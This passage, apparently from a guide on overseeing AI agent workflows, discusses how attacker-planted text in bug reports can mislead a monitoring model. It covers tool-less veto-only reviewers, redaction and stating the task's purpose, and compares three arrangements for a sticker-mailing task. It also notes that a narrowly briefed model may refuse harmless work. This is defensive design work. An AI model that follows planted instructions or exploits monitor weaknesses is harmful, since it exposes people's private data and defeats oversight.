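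Text planted by an attacker can also mislead the reviewer. All the injection transcripts from Pramod and colleagues contained a hostile instruction, even when the agent ignored it. The monitor that judged overall intent reacted to the instruction itself and gave the highest suspicion score to 63% of the harmless runs. Judging the agent's actions instead largely solved this. Planted text could also lead the reviewer to approve a harmful action, which would be more dangerous, and a low false-alarm rate doesn't rule that out.

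A reviewer with no tools, like a quarantined model, can do no damage beyond giving a wrong verdict. The developer can limit the damage further by letting the reviewer veto actions but not approve them, as *Agent libOS* does with its classifier.

The reviewer needs the sequence of actions, but it may not need all the data either. Code can often replace names and account numbers with placeholder IDs before the review. The monitor that scored only selected quotations did about as well as those that scored the full conversation, although the call that selected the quotations still read everything. Redaction can remove evidence the reviewer needs, because sometimes the only suspicious detail is the address a message is sent to.

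### Three arrangements for one harmless task

Suppose the maintainers of the project with the triage agent want to mail stickers to forty people who reported bugs. One step lists the reporters. Another looks up their postal addresses in a private file, which the reporters filled in so the project could send them things. A third emails the list to a printing company.

With a narrow brief, the model in the lookup step receives only "Find the home addresses of these forty people." Because it doesn't know the purpose, it is more likely to refuse when the task is harmless, and more likely to comply when someone plans to harass those people.

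The maintainers could pass the purpose to every step. One sentence saying that the addresses are for sending stickers would let the lookup model flag a request for phone numbers. The sentence contains no personal data, so the steps can otherwise stay separate. Ordinary code should copy the sentence from the maintainers' request, because a model that had read a hostile issue might change it.

There is indirect evidence that telling agents the purpose of their work helps. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) found that a reviewer given the agent's authorised purpose detected departures from it with an AUC of 94.9%, compared with 84.3% for one given only the record of actions. This evidence is indirect because the paper tested reviewers, not the agents doing the work. Knowing the true purpose can expose a step that doesn't fit it, but a dishonest user can supply a false one.

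A second possibility is a reviewer model without tools. Before the email goes out, code would send the reviewer the original request and the list of tool calls, with each address replaced by a placeholder but the recipient left visible. The reviewer could stop the email if it was going to anyone except the printing company. This check covers the whole sequence, but it adds a model call and some false alarms. A hostile bug report could also mislead the reviewer if the code included the report's text.

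People could instead read the logs each week. A maintainer knows whether the project ordered stickers, which no model in the workflow can verify. But by the time anyone reads the logs, the printing company or an attacker already has the addresses.

| | Purpose in every step | Reviewer without tools | People reading logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can judge the whole task | No one, though each step knows the reason | The reviewer | The maintainer |
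| Who else sees the addresses | No one | The reviewer, unless code removes them | Anyone with the logs, unless code removes them |
| Can it prevent the email? | Yes, if a model refuses | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | A false purpose | Planted text and false alarms | It comes too late |

For this task, the maintainers could reasonably state the purpose in every step and have the reviewer check only the email, the one action they can't undo. The weekly reading would then be most useful for finding runs the reviewer should have stopped. If they redact the addresses from the logs, they should keep the recipient of each email, since the maintainer needs to check it.
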